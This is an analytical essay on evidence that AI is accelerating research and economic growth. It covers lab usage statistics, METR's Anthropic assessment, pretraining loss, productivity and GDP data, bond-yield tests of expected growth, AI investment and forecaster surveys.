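Suppose a research project takes 50 weeks. Reading, programming, analysis and writing take 40 of them, and laboratory tests take the other 10. AI then makes the first 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, so it takes 4 weeks. The tests still take 10, and the project takes 14 weeks instead of 50:

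speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 3.6

If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 weeks, a fivefold speed-up. Tests now make up 71 percent of the time, so speeding them up would save more than speeding up the AI's part. Doubling the speed of the AI's part again would shorten the project from 14 weeks to 12, while doubling the speed of the tests would shorten it to 9.

A trial that measured only programming would show a tenfold gain here. The calculation also assumes that AI does the work as well as before. If bad analysis led the team to repeat the laboratory tests once, the project would take at least 24 weeks, and the gain would fall to a factor of about 2.

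### OpenAI's records

OpenAI has published two reports on how its researchers use coding agents. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) put that daily figure at $2,400 in October, which would come to about $600,000 over a 250-day working year.

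These figures measure how much researchers use agents, and higher spending on agents doesn't prove that research goes faster. Success rates are more informative, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
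| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October, the success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users. To see how useful such rates are, suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task, spends half an hour describing it and checking the result, and has to do the whole task by hand if the agent fails.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's expected time | Time saved |
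|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 6% |
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 8% |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 29% |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 62% |

Doubling the success rate from 23 to 46 percent therefore increases the researcher's time savings almost fivefold. The real savings may be larger, because a failed attempt often leaves something useful and a hint can make a failing attempt succeed. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

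OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If agents always completed 60 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 26 to 72 percent would double the overall completion rate from 23 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. That would be a very large shift, so better agents probably explain part of the rise, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

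The records show smaller gains in measures closer to finished research. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), by a forum user, points out that OpenAI's November charts show agent use rising roughly tenfold from July while experiments per researcher stay almost level. People still supply most of the direction. High-level planning makes up a tiny part of what agents write. In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers credit people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though agents helped with key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

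OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff or 30 percent of its compute. We can turn this into a rough estimate of what agents are worth. Assume that research output combines people and compute with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, that doubling both doubles output, and that people have a weight of w. If either sacrifice would exactly cancel the benefit of having agents, then

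gain from agents = (1/0.6)^w = (1/0.7)^(1−w)

The solution is w = 0.41 and a gain of 1.23, so agents would make research about 23 percent more productive. This estimate relies on answers to hypothetical questions, which METR's trial gives good reason to distrust. A team forced to shrink would also keep its best people, so losing 40 percent of its staff would reduce its output by less than 40 percent, and the true gain would be smaller.

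Google has released comparable data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time inside companies with estimates based on benchmark scores. The benchmark-based lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real requests are often vague. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If Naam is right, estimates that use METR's task lengths to predict how quickly AI takes over research, such as Tadepalli's, are probably too fast.

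### How much faster Anthropic's models improve

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026), METR's Thomas Kwa argues that individual researchers have therefore probably become more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

The inference depends on how well extra code substitutes for other work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code. If each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work (σ = 0), they could at most double their code output, so an eightfold rise rules that case out. If σ is 1, they still spend half their time on code, and total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But a reader of Kwa's post objected that easier coding may let a company test more ideas while good ones turn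 up about as often as before. In that case, most of the additional code is worth little.

Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "led", meaning Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, the share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, weighted by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings. If that 26 percent took no human time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would take 74 percent as much human time as before, a speed-up of 1.35 times. Claude also assists with work it doesn't lead, so the total gain could be larger.

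METR, an outside group, has checked part of this. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

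METR guesses, based on interviews and internal records, that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. There was no comparison group to test this against. If the guess is right, AI by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one using the main estimate, or about 1.3 times using the estimate for all developers.

The blogger nostalgebraist has a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI likewise found that the best score on its index grew 90 percent faster from April 2024. Improvement in Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when it did so by about the same factor. Perhaps Anthropic was just late in adopting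 the same training method.

METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Progress over the coming year should help distinguish between the explanations. Adopting a new training method would raise the rate of progress to a new steady level, while AI that keeps getting better at research should keep raising it.

Readers can't resolve this themselves, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the removal, which Anthropic said it made because the information could help competitors. In August the company had told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version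 was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. Unlike the materials-science paper, the assessment had outside reviewers who saw the data, but the public has to rely on their judgment.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. OpenAI is more cautious and expects the tasks hardest to automate, and possibly compute, to limit progress more as other work gets faster.

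### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, and later train it to follow instructions or reason at length. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts in the first stage, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

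OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. In this fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

Unlike Anthropic's code counts, this measures directly how good the models are, but it doesn't show who or what improved them. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of human research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect almost at once. The break in the data also comes shortly before the period when OpenAI's agents improved the most, so at least the start of the faster decline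 probably had other causes.

A sevenfold change in the rate of decline doesn't mean AI research became seven times as productive. OpenAI may have used far more compute for the later models, and how much a small fall in loss matters depends on which predictions improve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan published his company's loss curve and pointed out that the measure excludes reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

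Broader tests don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes a research note from December 5, 2026, in which METR proposes, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use additional output. This would mean that a model with a lower loss may gain less from working longer on a problem. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the loss data are weak evidence that AI is speeding up research as a whole.

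### Discoveries in mathematics and biology

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) reports that the algorithms it published that day include one for multiplying n-digit whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Most experts had believed this was impossible. The results show that AI can produce original research of the highest rank, which no trial with programmers could have shown.

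Estimating a rate of progress from such results is much harder. The improvement in multiplication is so slight that it may not make any real program faster. Checking results also takes work. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A computer can check a mathematical proof once somebody has written it in a formal language, but in most sciences researchers have to wait for an experiment.

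In a 2025 example, immunologists had spent months trying to explain a change in human immune cells. Given an unpublished chart, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed a likely mechanism within minutes and suggested an experiment that supported it. The model shortened the search for an explanation, but no model can make cells grow or respond sooner. OpenAI describes its science cases as "curated illustrations" and says they are not a systematic sample, so they can't show how often GPT-5's wrong explanations wasted biologists' time.

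Even if AI saved time on every project, a whole field might gain much less if its teams share equipment. Suppose 50 teams each do the project from the earlier example once a year, and every project needs 10 weeks on a laboratory machine. The teams share 20 machines, each of which can run for 50 weeks a year. With AI, each team could finish 3.6 projects a year, or about 179 in total, but the machines can handle only 100. The field's output would therefore double from 50 projects to 100, and teams would spend the time left over waiting for machines.

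The additional 50 projects may also be worth less than the original ones, because teams usually pursue their most promising ideas first. If AI helped them choose better ideas, the same machines could produce more discoveries, and a trial that measured only time saved would miss that benefit. Otherwise, the field would need more machines or faster tests to produce more discoveries.

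## National statistics and financial markets

If AI is already speeding up research and other work, some of the gain should appear in national output. US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1 percent (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). One fast quarter is weak evidence of such a gain, because growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. It was 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026).

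### Productivity, jobs and the labor share

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide to AI's effect than GDP, because GDP also grows when people work more. The figures below cover businesses outside farming and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
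| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Four quarters to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annual rate | 4.9% |

Productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but only 0.1 points faster than its postwar average. The speed-up started about three years before ChatGPT came out, and the period includes the COVID-19 pandemic.

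The 4.9 percent productivity growth is the fastest quarterly rate since 2020, and businesses did not increase hours worked. A month earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated 3.6 percent, and the revision of 1.3 points is larger than the yearly effect that many economists expect from AI. Over four quarters, productivity rose by 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations but fell by 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

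Flat hours could mean that machines are replacing people, or that few more people are available to hire. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, when payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs" (December 2026). According to Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026), Goldman Sachs thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. The bank counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month.

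The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI is a poor measure of displacement. Companies may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and the count misses jobs they never filled. AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs connected with data centers are 319,000 above their trend. This complicates measuring displacement by comparing jobs exposed to AI with unexposed ones, because some of the unexposed jobs are growing as a result of AI.

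The labor share fell to another record low in the third quarter, at 52.7 percent. Inflation-adjusted hourly pay rose 0.7 percent over the year, far less than productivity. But the labor share has been falling for decades, so the earlier trend alone would have produced a new low.

### How data centers raise GDP before AI raises productivity

GDP adds up spending on what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

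Suppose a company builds a data center for $1 billion, spending $600 million on imported chips and servers and $400 million on American construction and equipment. Investment rises by $1 billion and imports by $600 million, so GDP rises by $400 million, whether or not the data center ever runs a useful program.

In the third quarter of 2026, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, according to the first estimates in Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). Investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent. But imports of AI equipment also surged, and Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that these imports subtracted about as much from GDP growth as the investment added. The calculation doesn't separate out the construction of data centers and power stations, most of which is domestic.

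Some headlines mentioned only the imports subtracted from GDP. In November 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported an estimate that imported AI equipment took 1.5 percentage points off US growth. The subtraction only cancels equipment already counted as investment, so buying foreign chips doesn't shrink the economy.

Investment also has to keep rising to keep adding to *growth*. The five largest American builders of AI data centers plan to spend about $374 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to 1.2 percent of US GDP. If all of the increase were spent in the United States, with 60 percent of it going to imports, it would add about 0.5 percentage points to growth. If spending then stayed at the new level, it would add nothing to growth the next year, even though the companies would still be building data centers.

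### Why productivity statistics lag

Companies need time to reorganize around a new technology, and statisticians mostly don't count that effort as output. A firm with 100 workers might produce 100 units a year. In the first year of reorganizing, ten of them redesign the business around AI instead of doing their usual work, so the firm makes 90 units and its measured productivity falls by 10 percent. In the second year, all 100 do their usual work, the new process adds 10 percent, and the firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22 percent that year, although the lasting gain over the original level is only 10 percent.

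The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI after a few years of unremarkable statistics. But people can also use it to explain away any disappointing number, unless somebody measures how much hidden investment companies make.

### What AI has contributed so far

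Estimates of AI's contribution differ in whether they measure spending on AI or the effect of using it. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites an estimate by the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics that AI investment accounted for 0.4 percentage points, or about a fifth, of the 2.2 percent growth in the year to the end of 2025. The rough calculation from Korinek and colleagues' inputs, which estimates the effect of using AI, gave a total productivity gain of 0.3 percent by mid-2026.

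Neither figure shows how much the economy would have grown without AI, because nobody can observe that economy. AI has taken workers and money from other projects. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, points out that investment in buildings other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025, and that builders in some places can't find workers. Without AI, some of those buildings would have gone up. But rising share prices made people feel richer, and Baker thinks this caused much of the growth in consumer spending. AI's net effect on growth could be above or below 0.4 points.

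Prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter, in line with the rising rents for AI chips described earlier. Part of the additional spending therefore also went to higher prices rather than more computing power.

### Interest rates and expected growth

GDP statistics describe the past, but the price of a 30-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next 30 years. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher interest rate.

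Suppose a person can lend a dollar today and get back 1 + r dollars next year, after inflation. An additional dollar is worth less to richer people, and economists usually assume that its value is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption. With γ = 1, a person who consumes twice as much values another dollar half as much. People also discount the future at a rate ρ, out of impatience. If consumption grows at a rate g, the person doesn't mind whether to spend the dollar or lend it when

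1 = (1 + r) · (1 + g)^(−γ) / (1 + ρ)

which for small rates is approximately

r = ρ + γg

With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A risk of extinction also raises the real interest rate, because people who may not be alive next year have less reason to save. A yearly risk of 1 percent adds about one percentage point.

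*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses long-term real interest rates to test whether investors expect transformative AI, defined as AI that either raises world growth above 30 percent a year or causes human extinction. Expecting either outcome should raise these rates. Stock prices are harder to interpret, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

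The test works only if growth and interest rates move together. Chow and colleagues checked this with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap heavily, so this is less evidence than the number of data points suggests. Chow and colleagues got similar results using inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

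In their original 2023 forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within 30 to 50 years or investors were making a huge mistake.

The next table shows how much that conclusion depends on how sure investors are that growth will accelerate. It uses the same ρ and γ, and assumes that growth is 2 percent for 20 years and then, with the stated probability, 30 percent for the next ten.

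| Chance of explosive growth from year 20 | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A 10 percent chance of explosive growth barely changes a bond's yield. The bond pays the same amount whether or not growth takes off, but people value that payment far more if growth stays slow, so the slow case largely determines the price. Low rates in 2023 were therefore good evidence that few investors considered explosive growth nearly certain, but weak evidence that investors gave it no serious chance.

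### What rates have done since

By August 2026, real borrowing costs in major economies were at their highest in more than a decade, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). The American 30-year real yield passed 3 percent that month, up from the 2.7 percent that Wachter and Wachter used in their calculations in the spring. Expected inflation doesn't explain the increase, because it stayed at about 2.4 percent, according to *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

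A rise of 0.3 points is about what the table shows for a 10 percent chance of explosive growth, but heavy borrowing could easily produce it too. *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (The News International, 2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and a larger share to inflation and government deficits.

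The economist Robin Brooks blames government deficits for pushing up long-term yields. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), he compares corporate and government borrowing and finds that only government borrowing is large by historical standards. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he points out that long-term yields hardly moved in early November, when AI stocks fell sharply over fears of tighter rules for data centers. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies' borrowing drives yields. It is weaker evidence about whether expected growth does, because investors may have thought that tighter rules would only delay AI.

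Studying bond yields around the dates of AI news isolates the effect of AI more cleanly. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi excluded any one, two or three releases, and when they controlled for other economic news.

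Under the simple formula with γ at 2, this result would mean that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, the release would have lowered the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 points. It seems odd that investors would expect less growth because of better AI, and Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right.

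### Objections to the interest-rate test

Bond yields may fall even when total output is about to rise. One explanation is that the people who hold bonds don't expect to gain from AI. If AI's profits go mainly to the owners of AI companies, other savers may expect to become poorer and so save more, which lowers yields. Rich owners may also save much of what they gain and put part of it into safe bonds.

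Competition for wealth could instead raise interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the economist Caleb Maresca assumes that people's wealth when transformative AI arrives determines their share of the income it generates, so everyone tries to accumulate wealth beforehand. One-year interest rates in the model reach 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

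Risk also matters. If people are unsure how fast they will get richer, they save more as a precaution:

r = ρ + γg − ½ · γ(γ + 1) · σ_g²

where σ_g is the standard deviation of growth. With γ at 1, raising σ_g from 2 to 10 percent lowers the interest rate by about one point, which cancels an increase in expected growth from 2 to 3 percent. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this effect around model releases, but it could still hold down the general level of rates.

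Government finances could also explain the falling yields. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron, starts from official budget estimates that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the US government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect and makes government bonds safer. They calculate that 0.1 points of additional growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4 percent. Good news about AI could therefore lower yields even if nobody expects slower growth. This depends on Congress keeping the additional revenue, but Congress used up the surpluses of the late 1990s on tax cuts within a few years.

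Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Having more of the same goods makes another dollar less valuable, as the formula assumes. But if growth brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people might want more money in the future.

Investors may also have little incentive to correct a wrong price. An investor who expects AGI in 20 years can bet against long-term bonds, but makes money only once others come to agree. If nobody does until AGI arrives, the investor will by then be either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. The sensible response to such a belief is to spend more now, but millions of people would have to do so to move world interest rates.

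### What AI investment implies about future output

Companies have invested far more in AI than bond prices would suggest. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $150 billion in 2023 and $381 billion in 2025, and they forecast a total of about $755 billion for 2026. The 2026 total equals 2.4 percent of US GDP, well above the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, though far below the quarter of world output that the planner in *GATE* would invest. Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to be to justify this spending.

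The method assumes that a company keeps buying equipment until one more dollar's worth would only just cover its cost. In the model, the best amount of equipment is proportional to the productivity of the AI sector, so if companies want 2.7 times as much equipment, they must believe the sector has become 2.7 times as productive.

The calculation starts from the $155 billion that the five companies invested in 2022. If this only replaced old equipment, and a quarter wears out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will invest about $2,452 billion, including an estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027. That money has to raise the stock to M times its old level and replace what wears out in the meantime:

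2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + M − 1 + 0.75 · M)

The solution is M = 2.7. The AI sector made up 3.1 percent of GDP before the boom, so multiplying its output by 2.7 raises GDP by about 5 percent.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that 2029 and 2030 each have a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | GDP gain by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
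|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| "Singularity" | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The average gain is about 26 percent. Only the first row comes from investment data. The other two rows follow from Wachter and Wachter's assumption of 50 percent, which they chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so those rows don't show what companies believe.

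Amazon's 2022 investment included warehouses, but this has fairly little effect on the 5 percent figure. If half of the five companies' 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI, M would be between 4 and 5 and would apply to a sector half as large, so GDP would still rise by 5 to 6 percent.

A more serious problem is that the method measures managers' beliefs, which could be wrong, as they were at the companies that laid too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or each company's investment could be justified if it wins the market, even though together the companies build too much. Wachter and Wachter discuss both possibilities, and their results assume that the companies don't destroy value overall. The model also adds AI output to other output at fixed prices. If σ is below 1, AI services become cheaper as they become plentiful, and the larger gains shrink.

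In the model, the five companies would own about $1,670 billion of equipment after the first jump. That equipment would have to earn about $670 billion a year after other costs to cover wear and the assumed 15 percent return. Outsiders can compare this figure with AI revenue. If revenue falls far short of it for several years, the companies were probably too optimistic.

The model also weakens the interest-rate test by showing that modest bond yields can coexist with high expected growth. Long-run growth in the model averages about 7 percent a year, but even if AI came to make up the whole economy, the safe interest rate would rise by only about half a percentage point, because growth is so uncertain. The additional return that investors require on stocks would rise by about 3 points.

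### Borrowing and the risk of a bust

AI companies used to pay for most of this from profits, but now they borrow more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and others had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to 金融界. The total for the largest cloud companies was on track to pass $300 billion for the year, Reuters reported in "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges" (November 2026). The US government's deficit of about $1.9 trillion is more than six times that total, which supports Brooks's view of what moves bond yields.

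The Bank of England warned in the same report that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. Both companies then report growth, but a fall in demand for AI would reduce both the chipmaker's sales and the value of its investment. The Bank also said share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

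A bust could lower GDP even if AI kept improving. If the five companies cut their investment by a third from its expected 2027 level and 60 percent of the equipment was imported, GDP growth would fall directly by about 0.4 percentage points. It would fall further if households spent less as their shares lost value.

### What would count as a signal of acceleration

Productivity growth varies from year to year for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If it typically strays from its average by 1.5 points, the number of years it takes for a change to stand out clearly is about

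years = (2 × 1.5 / additional growth)²

The table applies this to the productivity gains in the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios.

| Scenario | Additional growth per year | Years until it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.12 points | 625 |
| Substantial | 0.51 points | 35 |
| Extreme | 2.10 points | 2 |

National productivity figures could reveal an extreme acceleration within a couple of years, but they will never be much use for detecting a small one. Data on particular industries could be more useful, if output per hour rose quickly in those where companies use AI heavily but not in others.

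Two or three years of productivity growth above 4 percent would be a sign that AGI is affecting the economy, particularly if it continued after AI investment had leveled off. A quarter or two of fast GDP growth would not be enough, especially while data center spending is still rising. The labor share has fallen by an average of less than 0.2 percentage points a year since the early 1950s, so another record low means little. A fall of 2 or 3 percentage points a year, as in the extreme scenario, would be new.

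In the bond market, the clearest sign that investors expect much faster growth would be a rise of several percentage points in long-term real yields that followed AI news and that deficits couldn't explain. The lack of such a rise is harder to interpret, because risk, unequal gains and safer government finances can all keep yields down even when investors expect much faster growth.

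## Forecasts, surveys and wagers

Growth forecasts vary widely depending on who makes them. According to Moll and Imas, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade. Large banks forecast that US growth will slow slightly in 2027, to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent, because they expect the AI investment boom to pass its peak (*华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网). Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists also expect growth to continue, but consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next recession.

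### How independent are the published forecasts?

Cunningham collected fourteen forecasts of AI's effect on growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points a year. In a later version, described in Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), he divides forecasters into "AI insiders" and "economists and institutionalists". Nearly all the economists expect an effect below 3 points, while the insiders expect much more.

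The low estimates agree partly because they share inputs. The International Monetary Fund's estimate for Europe uses the same exposure, profitability and savings figures as Acemoglu's, and the European Central Bank's uses his method. Like Acemoglu's estimate, the Penn Wharton Budget Model assumes that AI will be profitable in only 23 percent of exposed tasks. If that outdated figure is too low, several of these forecasts are too low for the same reason.

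The two highest numbers are 18 percent, from a scenario by Korinek and Suh, and 30 percent, from the GATE simulation. Neither is really a forecast. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, wrote that he didn't expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's survey

The most detailed survey, reported in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questions.

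They first estimated the chances of three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the *slow* scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the *moderate* scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the *rapid* scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, so the rapid scenario comes close to AGI. The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent.

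Respondents then forecast economic outcomes, both based on their own views of AI and assuming each of the three scenarios. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly US GDP growth based on their own views and assuming rapid progress.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, own views | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, rapid AI | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
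| 2045–2049, own views | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, rapid AI | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast was above 5.3 percent, even for the period two decades after AI overtakes people at most tasks. Economists were unsure, though, and their typical 80 percent range for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress ran from 1 to 7 percent.

They expected much larger changes in who receives the income. Rapid AI progress would make the economy about 25 percent larger by 2050 than in their main forecast, but the median household's income would be only 7 percent higher. The labor share would fall to 45 percent, and the richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of all wealth. AI would use 15 percent of the country's electricity, up from about 1 percent in 2024.

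The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They also mentioned aging, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

Only about 3 percent of the experts the institute invited completed the survey, and only two of the economists who did were on its list of especially well-known economists. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts toward them, and it ended before the advances in mathematics and research agents of late 2026. In February 2026, another of the institute's panels gave rapid progress a higher chance, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

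Some forecasts were also far from the medians. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster, gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance and predicted growth of 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050.

### Polls without numbers

Other polls ask economists only whether they agree with a statement. In late 2025, the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked two panels whether AI would cause "a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person over ten years in the United States and Western Europe. The results in the center's *AI and Growth* give more weight to confident answers.

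| | Strongly agree | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US panel | 4% | 42% | 47% | 8% |
| European panel | 2% | 42% | 50% | 6% |

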